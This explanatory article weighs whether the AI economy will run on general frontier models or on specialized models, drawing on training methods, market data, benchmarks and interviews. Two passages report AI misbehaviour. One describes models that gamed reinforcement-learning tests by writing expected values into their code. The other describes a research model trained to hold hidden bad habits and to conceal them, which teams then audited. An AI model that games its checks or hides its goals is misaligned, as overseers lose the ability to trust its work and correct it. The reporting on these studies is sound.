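# Will the AI economy run on one general frontier model or many specialized models?

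## General and specialized models, and what the dispute is about

A general model is an AI model trained on broad data and used for many unrelated tasks, such as writing software, summarizing contracts and tutoring schoolchildren. A specialized model is trained or adapted to perform well at one task or in one domain. Frontier models are the most capable general models at a given time. AI developers, executives and economists disagree about whether a few frontier models will do most of the economy's AI work or whether smaller, adapted and domain-specific models will do a large part of it. The outcome will affect who makes money and who holds power. A business that rents a frontier model pays the model's maker for every request, whereas a business with its own model pays mainly for computers and staff.

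Specialized models came first. AlexNet, an image-recognition network, turned the field toward neural networks in 2012. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, recalled in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*) that researchers still trained a separate network for each task after that, such as classifying images or translating text. Large language models, which learn from all kinds of text, later replaced these separate networks for most language tasks.

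### How developers make a general model

The first and largest stage is pre-training. The developer gathers trillions of tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one) and trains a neural network to predict each token from the ones before it. At every position, the network assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave the token that came next. This loss is 4.6 when *p* is 0.01 and 0.7 when *p* is 0.5. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, told Patel in *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?* that this amounts to a very dense reward, because the network receives some signal at every token.

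Karpathy says that a network gains both knowledge and general procedures for solving problems from pre-training. The knowledge is extensive but blurry, because the training text, which Patel put at 15 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3, has to fit into billions of parameters. Karpathy therefore compares what a model retains from training to a person's memory of a book read a year ago, and the text a user supplies with a question to working memory.

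The next step is fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples or tasks, such as good answers to users' questions. After that comes reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries tasks and an algorithm adjusts it according to a score for the result. In the earliest common form, people compared pairs of answers and the training favored the kind they preferred. Sholto Douglas, who works on RL at Anthropic, told Patel that this brings answers closer to what people want without necessarily making the model better at anything difficult, and that people are poor judges who favor longer answers. The newer form bases scores on results that a computer can check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right or a program passes its tests. Models can still score well without solving the problem. Douglas described models that worked out what a test was checking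 and wrote the expected values into their code.

RL gives far less signal per attempt than pre-training does, and none if the model never succeeds at the task. At OpenAI, Karpathy worked on an early agent meant to operate web pages by keyboard and mouse. He now thinks the project came much too soon, because rewards were too rare for a network that had not been pre-trained. Developers today train such agents on top of a language model, but how much RL then adds is in dispute. Patel cited a Tsinghua University study in which a pre-trained model, given enough attempts, could answer questions as well as a model that had been through RL. If that holds generally, RL makes good answers more likely but adds no new ones, and a firm that trains a model for its own field can only improve abilities the model already has. Douglas replied that the study probably used much less computing power for RL than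 pre-training had taken, and pointed to DeepMind's systems for Go and chess, which learned to play beyond human level from RL alone.

### Three routes to a specialized model

A developer can train a specialized model from scratch on data from one domain. DeepMind did so with AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

The second route is to adapt an existing model by fine-tuning, RL or both. The starting point is usually an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and adapt. (Open-weight is a weaker condition than open-source. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of training data that the standard definition of open source requires.) *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reported two cases from that summer. Thomson Reuters built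 Thomson-1 on a system it had developed from Qwen, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Alibaba, and moved document-review work from Anthropic's Claude to Thomson-1. The legal software firm Harvey further trained Kimi K3, a model by the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, to create a model for legal work called Harvey Tenet.

Distillation, the third route, trains one model on the outputs of another, usually a larger and stronger one. The simplest version collects the stronger model's answers and fine-tunes the smaller model on them. In January 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek made a set of small reasoning models by training versions of Qwen and Llama on answers from its much larger R1. Distillation can also produce a small general model if the answers cover a wide enough range of tasks.

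A business can also keep the same model and change its scaffolding, the software around the model that supplies its tools, data, memory and checks. A law firm that loads the relevant contracts into a general model's working memory gets some of what a legal model would offer, without training anything. Instructions alone can also matter. Bricken mentioned a long prompt by the journalist Kelsey Piper that has the model guess where a photograph was taken by forming five hypotheses and assigning each a probability. Bricken had not run a controlled comparison, but doubted that the model would do as well without the prompt.

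Finally, a business can use several models. Routing sends each request to whichever model suits it, often the cheapest that is good enough. In *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*, Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, gave Patel the example of the "auto" setting in GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's programming assistant, which picks a model according to the request.

### Breadth, size and ownership

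People who argue for "specialized models" often mean a model with a narrow range, a small model that is cheap to run, or a model that the user controls. A buyer chooses each separately.

Models range from narrow to general. AlphaFold is at the narrow end, since it cannot answer a question in English. Harvey Tenet is specialized in that Harvey trained it for legal work, but it began as a general model, and that kind of training does not necessarily remove its other abilities.

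A model's size determines its running cost. For each token, a language model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter, so a model with a tenth of the active parameters needs about a tenth of the computation. Small models lose some capability. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of tests, Mozilla put the best model that fits on one server ten points below the top score, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip twenty-three points below. A small model can still be general. OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano, the cheapest in its family, accepts the same range of questions as the larger models. Karpathy's proposed "cognitive core", which would keep the ability to reason but little factual knowledge, would also be small and general, but it remains a research goal. Some specialized models are large, such as Harvey Tenet, whose base model, Kimi K3, is unusually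 big for an open-weight model.

Ownership concerns who holds a model's parameters and decides when they change. A company can run its own copy of a general open-weight model, adapted or not, and no supplier can withdraw it. A company that rents a narrow model from a vendor controls neither the parameters nor when they change. Mozilla's report also includes cases from outside the large companies. To keep control, a broadcaster in New Zealand builds its own narrow speech models for te reo Māori, under a license that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. Farmers in East Africa diagnose cassava disease with a narrow model that has to be small because it runs on a phone without a signal.

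The distinction matters when interpreting market data, because a company that replaces Claude with an unmodified DeepSeek model changes its costs and supplier but still uses a general model.

### The market in late 2026

Several companies make frontier models of similar quality. In March 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), four of them were within 22 points of each other on Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by people's votes between pairs of anonymous answers. Anthropic had 1,503 points, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481, followed by Alibaba at 1,449 and DeepSeek at 1,424. On Arena's scale, Anthropic's lead over OpenAI means that voters would prefer the answer from Anthropic's model about 53% of the time.

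The leading labs also sell ranges of models. At the start of November 2026, an index that the data company Databricks compiles from its customers' traffic listed Fable, Opus and Sonnet models from Anthropic, and Astra, Sol, Luna and Nano models from OpenAI. The labs seldom disclose their models' sizes, but prices give an idea of how widely they vary. The hosting company Vercel runs a gateway through which software developers reach many labs' models. In July, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), GPT-5 Nano cost a sixth of the gateway's average price per token, and Anthropic's cheapest model, Haiku 4.5, cost just over two-thirds of it.

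Open-weight models trail the closed frontier by about four months. The research group Epoch AI bases that estimate on its index of capabilities. Mozilla calculated a lag of 4.4 months from the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The closed leader handled tasks 1.74 times as long as the open leader did, and the closed models' task length doubled every 5.5 months, so the lag is log₂ 1.74 × 5.5, or 4.4 months. Because Mozilla champions open software, it is reassuring that its estimate agrees with Epoch's. The gap varies widely between kinds of work. In Mozilla's comparison, Kimi K3 led on building web pages, but Anthropic's Fable 5 led it by 92 points on professional knowledge work, enough to win about 63% of comparisons.

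The best current figures on how business use divides come from companies that handle the traffic or the payments. Of these, Vercel's series shows the fastest change. Its August figures come from *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026), and the earlier ones from Vercel's own report.

| Month, 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|
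| April | 11% | under 4% |
| June | 29% | under 4% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% |
| August | 56% | 14% |

By October the token share had passed 70%, according to heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026). The two columns differ because a token from a closed model cost on average 7.8 times as much as one from an open-weight model in August. In July, Anthropic alone accounted for 65% of spending and 30% of tokens. The spending figures are estimates because Vercel values every request at list price and ignores discounts.

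Large enterprises seem to have moved later. Blake (2026) reported in *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* that Databricks found open-weight models' share of tokens rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November. The comparison covers only models that Databricks hosts, so it excludes Claude traffic that customers send directly to Anthropic. This may make the open-weight share look larger than it is across those customers' whole use. Databricks and Vercel both sell access to many models and gain when customers mix them.

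Payment data are more favorable to the frontier labs. Ramp, a corporate card and bill-payment company, tracks what its American business customers buy. Its economist Kharazian (2026) reported in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that 44.8% of those businesses paid Anthropic in October 2026, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok. The top models of Anthropic and OpenAI (Opus, Fable, Sol and Astra) took 69.5% of spending, slightly more than the month before. In Ramp's data, 1% of businesses supply 80% of the two labs' revenue, and engineering teams account for 72% of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department. Nolan reported that platforms serving open-weight models reached 6.1% of AI-buying businesses in July, up from 4.5% in January.

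Customers also switch between models readily. On Vercel's gateway, three in four teams with substantial traffic changed at least a tenth of their mix of models between June and July. Those changes account for the entire 13.6% fall in the average price per token over that period. The heaviest workloads used more than thirty models on average, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway production index*.

Vercel's and Databricks' figures can't be used to count the businesses that run a version of a model that they trained themselves. Vercel's open-weight figures cover four Chinese labs that serve their own models, and Databricks sorts traffic by model family. Surveys provide closer but still inconclusive evidence. In a survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 79% of developers used open models, 71% used closed ones and 50% used both. The venture firm Menlo Ventures found that companies bought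 76% of their AI solutions in 2025 and built 24%, according to Aigazine, but a solution "built in-house" can run on a rented frontier model. Investors' surveys should also be read with caution. Menlo gave Anthropic 40% of the enterprise market and OpenAI 27%, while a chart by the venture firm a16z, which The Decoder reproduced, gave OpenAI about 56% of spending. Menlo invests in Anthropic, as *Executive Summary*, an online review of the market, points out, and a16z invests in OpenAI.

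Buyers are therefore moving rapidly toward cheap models that they could own, while still spending heavily on frontier models. The figures are very little help in judging whether the cheap models are general or specialized. DeepSeek's V4 Flash, the most heavily used model on Vercel's gateway in July with nearly a fifth of all tokens, was a cheap general model.

### Who holds which position

Much of the public argument took place on Patel's podcast in 2025. The table lists the main positions and each person's role at the time.

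| Who | Role | Date | Position | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken | Researchers, Anthropic | 2025 | General models, with more RL, will be able to do most office work | Employer sells general models |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive, OpenAI | 2024 | General models will overtake products that only patch their weaknesses | Company sells general models |
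| Demis Hassabis | Chief executive, Google DeepMind | 2025 | A general model will call on specialized systems as tools | Google sells general models; Hassabis also heads Isomorphic Labs, which uses specialized ones to design drugs |
| Andrej Karpathy | Founder, Eureka Labs, an education company | 2025 | A small cognitive core can do the reasoning and look up the facts | No frontier model to sell |
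| Satya Nadella | Chief executive, Microsoft | 2025 | Businesses will use many models, including their own | Microsoft sells cloud computing and software, and owns part of OpenAI |
| Eric Drexler | Researcher, University of Oxford | 2019 | Advanced AI will take the form of many task-focused services | None known |

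## The case that general models win

The main argument for general models is that broad training has already overtaken specialized training once. Sholto Douglas made this argument to Patel in May 2025. Fine-tuning a language model the size of OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) for a task made it dramatically better at that task. GPT-4 (2023) was trained on much more varied text with far more computing power, and it did better across the individual tasks than smaller fine-tuned models. Douglas thinks RL is at an earlier point on the same path. Models are still best at what they have practiced, but he expects their skills to generalize more widely as labs put more computing power into RL.

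Pre-training data is already varied because the web contains text about almost everything, but in RL somebody has to build each task and a way to score it. Douglas's forecast therefore depends on transfer, meaning how much training on one kind of task improves a model at another.

### Transfer and shared concepts

Douglas's example of transfer came from Trenton Bricken's work at Anthropic. A team there trained a model on fake news articles that attributed 52 bad habits to AI systems, such as recommending chocolate in recipes, and then trained it to conceal this. The model took up the habits. Other teams had three days to find out what was wrong with it, and one did so in 90 minutes. Bricken later gave a version of Claude the same instructions and a set of analysis tools, and it found the fault on its own. Douglas said nobody had used RL to train Claude for such investigations, yet it managed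 work that mixes science, programming and an understanding of language. Labs train models heavily in programming, so the example mostly shows a model combining skills it already had. RL on hard problems teaches models to drop a failing approach and try another, but Bricken, who was more cautious than Douglas, said this habit was not yet generalizing very well.

Bricken's research suggests why breadth might help. His team looks for features, which are patterns of activity inside a network that correspond to concepts. Using only text, the team found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. The same feature became active when a colleague showed the model a photograph of the bridge. Later work found that the model uses the same internal concepts of large and small, or hot and cold, in several languages. Douglas added that small models keep separate neurons for different languages,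 whereas larger models share more, despite having more room to keep them separate. If a model represents legal liability once for all languages, training on English contracts should also improve its work on Portuguese ones. However, this evidence concerns what models learn from text and images, and it gives little indication of whether practice at programming makes a model better at accounting.

Douglas also expects the distinction between big and small models to disappear. He said most robotics companies run a small, fast model for movement under a larger one that plans, partly because they cannot train the large one themselves. A company that could train it would eventually need only one model, which would use as much computation as each task required. Small models would then lose much of their price advantage. Models already vary how much they write before answering, but varying the computation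 for each token is harder. Bricken noted that a network that finds an answer in its early layers can pass it through the rest unchanged. In a standard network, the computer still runs those layers, so this saves no computation. The leading labs were still selling separate large and small models in late 2026.

### Altman's warning to startups

Sam Altman drew a business conclusion from the same trend in a 2024 podcast interview, 20VC's *Sam Altman & Brad Lightcap @ OpenAI*. He said a company that builds on language models can either assume the models will stay as they are and build products around their limits, or assume they will keep improving at the same pace. Altman thought 95% of the world should bet on improvement, but that many startups had done the opposite. He said OpenAI would "steamroll" those startups just by doing its fundamental job. Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer,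 conceded that the models of the day were "not that good", but expected them to get much better very quickly.

Altman's warning applies to a specialized model only if its advantage is a skill that the next general model will have. A product that corrects a model's arithmetic loses its purpose when the model learns to calculate, but one that connects a model to a hospital's records becomes more useful as the model improves. A startup founder who replied in Fortune (2024) read the warning more broadly, as a threat to any product near OpenAI's own, and answered that the startup was solving real problems for its users. Altman also said that open-source models would have a place, and that many customers would use both those and managed services.

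### Domain models against general ones

Bloomberg, the financial data company, used its large private archive to train a 50-billion-parameter model from scratch, which Wu, Irsoy, Lu and colleagues described in *BloombergGPT* (2023). The training corpus combined 363 billion tokens of financial text with 345 billion tokens of general text. The model beat open general models of comparable size on financial tasks.

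GPT-4 appeared the same month. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) compared it with Bloomberg's published scores. On questions that require calculations from company reports, GPT-4 got 76% right when it reasoned step by step, compared with 43% for BloombergGPT. But BloombergGPT was slightly better at picking out the names of people, companies and places in financial documents, scoring 61 to GPT-4's 57, and an old statistical method trained only for that task scored 83. A small language model fine-tuned to classify headlines about gold prices scored 95, against 86 for GPT-4. Specialized models thus kept their lead on fixed labeling tasks for which people had already prepared many examples, but were far behind on reasoning.

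The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of financial training data, because OpenAI used about a hundred times as much computation to train GPT-4 as Bloomberg used for its model, by outside estimates. BloombergGPT's wins over general models nearer its own size suggest that the financial data helped. It didn't help enough to make up for the difference in scale, and few companies outside the AI industry could have paid to close that gap.

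In medicine, Google fine-tuned its general model PaLM 2 on medical questions to make Med-PaLM 2, which scored 86.5% on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination. Later in 2023, Nori, Lee, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft, which had a large stake in OpenAI, reached 90.2% with OpenAI's GPT-4 and no further training (*Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*). Their prompting method, Medprompt, shows the model similar questions with known answers and reasoning written by GPT-4, then asks the new question several times with the options in a different order and takes the most common answer. GPT-4 scored about 82% with a plain prompt, so it needed Medprompt to beat Med-PaLM 2. A year later, the same group found that OpenAI's o1-preview scored 96% with a simple prompt, which made the medical training and most of Medprompt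 unnecessary for this test.

Medical fine-tuning often helps less than developers report. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg, Lipton and colleagues, 2024) compared medical language models with the general models they were built from, using the best prompt for each model. With three worked examples in the prompt, the medical version was better in 12% of comparisons, no different in 50% and worse in 38%.

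Those models are all old now. More recent specialists have come closer to the general models of their own date:

- Google's MedGemma, an open-weight medical model with 27 billion parameters, scored 87.7% on MedQA in 2025. The general model of the same size that Google built it from scored 74.9%. DeepSeek's R1, a much larger general model, was less than three points ahead of MedGemma, and by Google's estimate cost about ten times as much to run.
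- In finance, Liu, Guo, Lou and colleagues (2025) described a model with 7 billion parameters in *Fin-R1*. It averaged 75.2 across five financial tests, against 78.2 for R1, and beat R1 on the two that involve calculations from company reports. They made it by training a small Qwen model on R1's answers and then applying RL.

In both cases the general model had the higher overall score and the specialist was far cheaper. Each specialist's developers ran the tests. Both specialists began as general models, and Fin-R1 learned much of its financial reasoning from the model it was compared with. The record since 2023 is therefore strong evidence against training a domain language model from scratch, as Bloomberg did, but much weaker evidence against adapting a general one.

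### Mathematics and proteins

Google DeepMind has tried both specialized and general models in mathematics. In 2024 it tested two specialized systems on that year's problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. AlphaProof wrote proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. Together they solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into formal language first, and the systems needed up to three days for some of them.

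A year later DeepMind used a version of Gemini, its general model. Gemini read the problems in English, wrote ordinary proofs within the contest's time limit of four and a half hours and scored 35, enough for gold. Specialized preparation still mattered, but DeepMind applied it to a general model, giving this version of Gemini extra RL on mathematical reasoning, a collection of good solutions and some general advice on olympiad problems.

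This history fits Douglas's explanation of why DeepMind's game-playing systems never became general. When a system learns Go by playing against itself, one side wins each game, so even an untrained network gets a useful signal. An untrained network gets no such signal on most real tasks, so reinforcement learning on them became practical only once language models could sometimes succeed.

By 2026 general models were solving problems that had defeated mathematicians. In May an OpenAI model settled a well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points, and in September the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that in the summer an employee asked an unreleased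 version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. Claude failed, but proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie where the hypothesis puts them, up from the previous best of 41.6%. On November 20 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a full proof, found with Claude, in 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked the proof.

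Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The problem concerns the permanent, a quantity computed from a square table of numbers. As Aaronson explained in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent of an *n* × *n* table by additions and multiplications takes at least exp(*c*(log *n*)^(4/3)) steps for some constant *c*, while OpenAI's has 5/4 in place of 4/3. Since *n*^*k* equals exp(*k* log *n*), both bounds eventually exceed every polynomial. Claude found Anthropic's proof, wrote the paper and translated the argument into Lean, as 张 reported in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (2026). In 2024 AlphaProof had needed people to translate into Lean for it.

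These results make it hard to argue that the most difficult work in a field requires a model built for that field, but they are weaker evidence about the rest of the economy. A computer can check a proof, which makes mathematics close to ideal for RL, and Williams warns that the ability may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming. Anthropic also used an internal research version of Claude, which may differ from the models its customers use.

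Biologists still use AlphaFold, and no general language model has replaced it. It learned to predict the positions of atoms in proteins from well over a hundred thousand structures that laboratories had measured over decades. The web has plenty of text about proteins, but that text contains little of this structural data. Demis Hassabis, whose company makes both AlphaFold and Gemini, expects general models to call such systems as tools. A biologist would put a question to Gemini, which would run AlphaFold and interpret the result. AlphaFold would remain in use, but the general model would do most of the other work.

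### Whether labs buy breadth one skill at a time

Critics explain the breadth of general models another way, arguing that labs pay for it one skill at a time. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments for the labs, where models learn to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. Patel quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who compares this with the expert systems of earlier decades, when programmers wrote specialists' knowledge into software as rules. Labs now pay doctors and PhDs to supply questions and worked answers instead.

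Andrew Ng, founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives a similar account in *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*. The first language models were broad because they learned from the public web, but labs have now used nearly all of it. To improve a model in one programming language or a niche of finance, researchers may have to find or generate data for that subject, clean it and rewrite it. Ng accepts that models generalize to a limited degree, and he expects this generalization and piecemeal additions of data to keep progress rapid.

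Douglas conceded part of this in the 2025 interview. Patel asked whether a model would reliably do his taxes by the end of 2026, and Douglas replied that it would if someone at a lab cared enough to train it on the tax code. Patel also asked for public evidence that RL on mathematics and programming improves other abilities. Douglas pointed to an OpenAI paper in which doctors wrote criteria for grading answers to medical questions and models applied them. The paper shows that labs can score medical answers, and so can train on them, but it does not show that RL on mathematics improves those answers.

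Huan, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They examined more than twenty open-weight models tuned for reasoning and found that most that had improved at mathematics did not carry the gains into other fields. They then trained their own versions of one Qwen model on mathematics alone. The versions trained by reinforcement learning also improved elsewhere, while those trained to imitate worked solutions often lost general abilities. This supports Douglas on the direction of the effect, though at a small scale.

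RL's need for computing power is a separate problem for his forecast. Measurements of pre-training show that loss falls predictably as computation grows. Patel pointed out that no such public trend exists for RL. He cited an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord, based on OpenAI's published charts, that RL would need about a million times more computation to give a gain comparable to one GPT generation. If Ord is right, labs will run out of chips long before the GPT-4 pattern repeats, unless their methods become much more efficient.

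Bricken and Douglas told Patel that even if skills do not transfer and a lab has to teach a model every office task by hand, the cost is trivial compared with the salaries companies pay for that work. This favors a general model because, as Patel noted, a lab pays to train a skill once and every copy of the model then has it. A specialist firm that trains the same skill has fewer customers to spread the cost over. The reasoning holds as long as new skills do not damage old ones. A very small model may lack the capacity for many skills, and a narrow model could then be better at the same price.

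Patel later answered that teaching skills in advance works for common tools such as browsers but leaves out much of what employees do. At a dinner he described, a biologist said her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that AI labs could easily train a model for that. Patel objected that each biology lab prepares its slides differently, and that training a model for every such task would cost more than it saved. His objection also counts against specialized models, since a firm that fine-tunes its own model has to create training for the same small tasks. It does support specialized models for skills that thousands of people in one company share and that no outside AI lab has the data to teach.

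## The case for many smaller and specialized models

A general model stores far more knowledge than any one task needs. A law firm that uses one to review contracts is paying to run a model that has memorized song lyrics and chess openings. People who favor smaller models think developers can separate the ability to reason from most of this knowledge, or at least train cheaper models for the narrow jobs that make up much of a company's work.

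### Karpathy's cognitive core

Andrej Karpathy thinks much of the knowledge stored in language models does harm. He told Patel in October 2025 that a model can recite a random string of characters after seeing it once or twice in training. People can't memorize this easily, which forces them to look for general patterns. Karpathy thinks models rely too much on memorized material, and he suspects this is why agents do badly on problems unlike anything on the web. The cognitive core he proposes would lack most facts, but it would recognize when it lacked one and look it up.

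Karpathy blames the size of today's models on their training data. A random document from a pre-training set is usually junk, such as a string of stock-ticker symbols. Labs need large networks to compress all of it, and most of that capacity goes to memorization. If a capable model narrowed the data down to the parts that teach reasoning, a much smaller network could learn from them. Karpathy guesses that a billion parameters would be enough, about a thousandth of the size of the leading models at the time. At two bytes per parameter, the model would take 2 GB, small enough to fit on a phone.

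Patel thought even this estimate was too high. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, with about 20 billion parameters, was already better than the original GPT-4, which Patel said had more than a trillion. If that trend continued, the core might need only tens of millions of parameters. Karpathy replied that a model needs some basic knowledge, because one that had to look everything up could not think a problem through.

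He expected it would take 20 years before people could have a productive conversation with a billion-parameter model. He also expected developers to distill the core from a much better model, as they now do with almost every small model. Developers would therefore still have to build the frontier model first, even if the core then took over much of its work.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, disputed the idea in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*. He agreed that carrying less information saves computation but doubted that knowledge gets in the way of thinking. He wrote that a version of himself with the same raw intelligence but much less knowledge would be "kind of dumb" in practice. He also argued that the junk text is probably useful, since labs could easily filter it out but don't. He predicted that a billion parameters would be enough only for simple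 jobs on a phone.

Microsoft's Phi models offer some evidence that clean data and distillation can shrink models. In 2023 its researchers trained Phi-1, a programming model with 1.3 billion parameters, on about 7 billion tokens of filtered web text and textbook-style lessons written by GPT-3.5. It solved 51% of HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. StarCoder, an open model with twelve times as many parameters and over a hundred times as much training text, solved 34%. Phi-3-mini, a general model from 2024 with 3.8 billion parameters, nearly matched GPT-3.5 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam (69% against 71%), but was far behind on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall (64% against 86%). The small model lost facts faster than other abilities, as Karpathy would predict. However, GPT-3.5 was a weak standard even then, and neither result shows whether a model with few facts can do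 difficult work.

### Why few species have appeared

Karpathy returned to the subject in March 2026 on the podcast *No Priors* (transcribed by Versolexis). He said labs were trying to build a "monoculture", one model that is intelligent in every domain. He expected more "speciation", as in animals, whose brains have adapted to many niches. Small models would keep the cognitive core but specialize in particular tasks, which they would do faster and more cheaply.

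Guo asked whether a shortage of computing power would cause this. Karpathy conceded that little speciation had happened yet, and gave two reasons. Labs don't know what their customers will ask, so their models have to cover everything. Developers also lack reliable ways to change a model's parameters without damaging its other abilities, whereas adding text to its working memory is easy and usually works. His one example of a promising niche was mathematics in Lean, for which developers had released a few specialized models. By November general models were writing record-breaking proofs in Lean, so it now looks like a poor niche for a specialized model.

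He also doubted that skills transfer well. He said a model that can work on a program for hours still tells the same joke about atoms that chatbots told three or four years ago, because nobody has trained it to tell better ones. This supports the critics who think labs make models more general by training them on one skill at a time.

### Small models inside agents

Most AI agents send every request to one large general model, although many of the requests are simple and repetitive, such as putting an answer into a fixed format. In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), researchers at the chipmaker NVIDIA proposed that a company record its agent's requests, group the similar ones, fine-tune a small model for each group, and repeat the process as more data come in. They defined a small model as one that can run on an ordinary consumer device, which in 2025 meant a limit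 of about 10 billion parameters.

"Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" estimates the share of requests that small models could take over in three open-source agents: about 40% for Open Operator, which carries out tasks on websites, 60% for MetaGPT, which writes software, and 70% for Cradle, which operates computer programs through the screen. The researchers based these estimates on their judgment of the kinds of request each agent makes. They did not swap in small models and measure the results.

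By late 2026, smaller models could do some work that had recently needed a frontier model. Amazon (2026) compared thirteen models on software tasks from its own businesses. Inkling 2 Small, an open-weight model, completed 51% of the tasks, compared with 41% for Claude Opus 4.8, the previous generation of Anthropic's model, and 85% for the newer Opus 5.5. (Amazon gives no parameter counts, so "small" may mean only that the model's maker also sells a larger one.) On Amazon's set of very long tasks, Inkling 2 Small completed 6% and Opus 5.5 completed 60%. On GDPval-AA, a test of professional work, Inkling 2 Small scored 88.4, almost level with Opus 5.5 at 90.8. How much work a small model can take over therefore depends heavily on how long and difficult the tasks are.

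### Routing and the cost of failure

The cost of AI gives companies a strong reason to divide their work between models. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that Uber said it had used up its whole 2026 AI budget in four months. A router can choose a model for each request in advance, or it can try a cheap model first and send only the failed requests to an expensive one.

A compound system combines several models, tools and checks in one job. A large model might plan a piece of software while small ones write and test the parts. The survey *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) recommends small models as the default in such systems, with large ones reserved for difficult reasoning, safety-critical judgments and very long documents. It argues that agents often lose more time to coordinating steps and moving data than to lack of knowledge. Lin (2026), in *Agent swarms and the new model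 economics*, compared two generations of a system in which many agents together built the database program SQLite from scratch, and found that better coordination gave similar quality at a fraction of the cost.

Suppose a small model costs 1 per attempt and succeeds on 65% of tasks, while a large one costs 10 and succeeds on 85%. If a company can check each answer perfectly and for free, it can try the small model first and send only the failures to the large one. The average cost per task is 1 + 0.35 × 10 = 4.5, less than half the cost of always using the large model. The company loses no quality, because the large model still attempts every task the small one fails.

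Many tasks have no such check. If errors go unnoticed and each costs *F* to fix, the small model costs an average of 1 + 0.35*F* per task, and the large one costs 10 + 0.15*F*. The small model is cheaper only if *F* is less than 45.

Human review lies between these two cases. Suppose a person reviews every answer, at a cost of *c* per review. Trying the small model first costs 4.5 + 1.35*c*, because 35% of tasks need a second review. Using the large model alone costs 10 + *c*. Trying the small model first therefore saves money if a review costs less than about 16.

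According to Amazon, Ergo, the open-weight model it released on December 1, succeeded on 65.4% of a set of software tasks, while Opus 5.5 succeeded on 85.3%. The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud division put Ergo's cost at $1.41 per task, a tenth of Opus's, and advises companies to count retries and human review before relying on that saving. At that price, Ergo is the better choice only if an undetected failure costs less than about $63, and an hour of a software engineer's time can easily cost more.

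Ergo illustrates the effect of price rather than of specialization. *AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads* (Gillin, 2026) reported that the model has 1.1 trillion parameters and uses 55 billion at a time. Amazon built it mainly for programming and agents but also promotes it for checking legal documents and sorting customers' emails.

The result is sensitive to both ratios. In *Amazon Ergo 1.0 for Agents*, the software developer Adam Bien ran an agent that turns podcast transcripts into web pages, once with each model. Ergo cost between a fifth and a third as much as Opus, and its result had 20 verified links, compared with 32 for Opus. At that price ratio, with success rates unchanged, the most a failure can cost falls from 45 to between 10 and 20. On Amazon's very long tasks, Ergo succeeded 20.5% of the time and Opus 60.1%. With those success rates,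 trying Ergo first would save only about 10% even at a tenth of the price, because most tasks would still go to Opus.

Published scores can also mislead a company deciding which model to use for each task. Amazon found that Ergo scored slightly higher than Opus 5.5 on DeepSWE, a public programming test (74.2 to 71.3), but 20 points lower on Amazon's private tasks. Amazon considers the private tasks more objective because it kept them out of Ergo's training data.

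### Cursor's Composer

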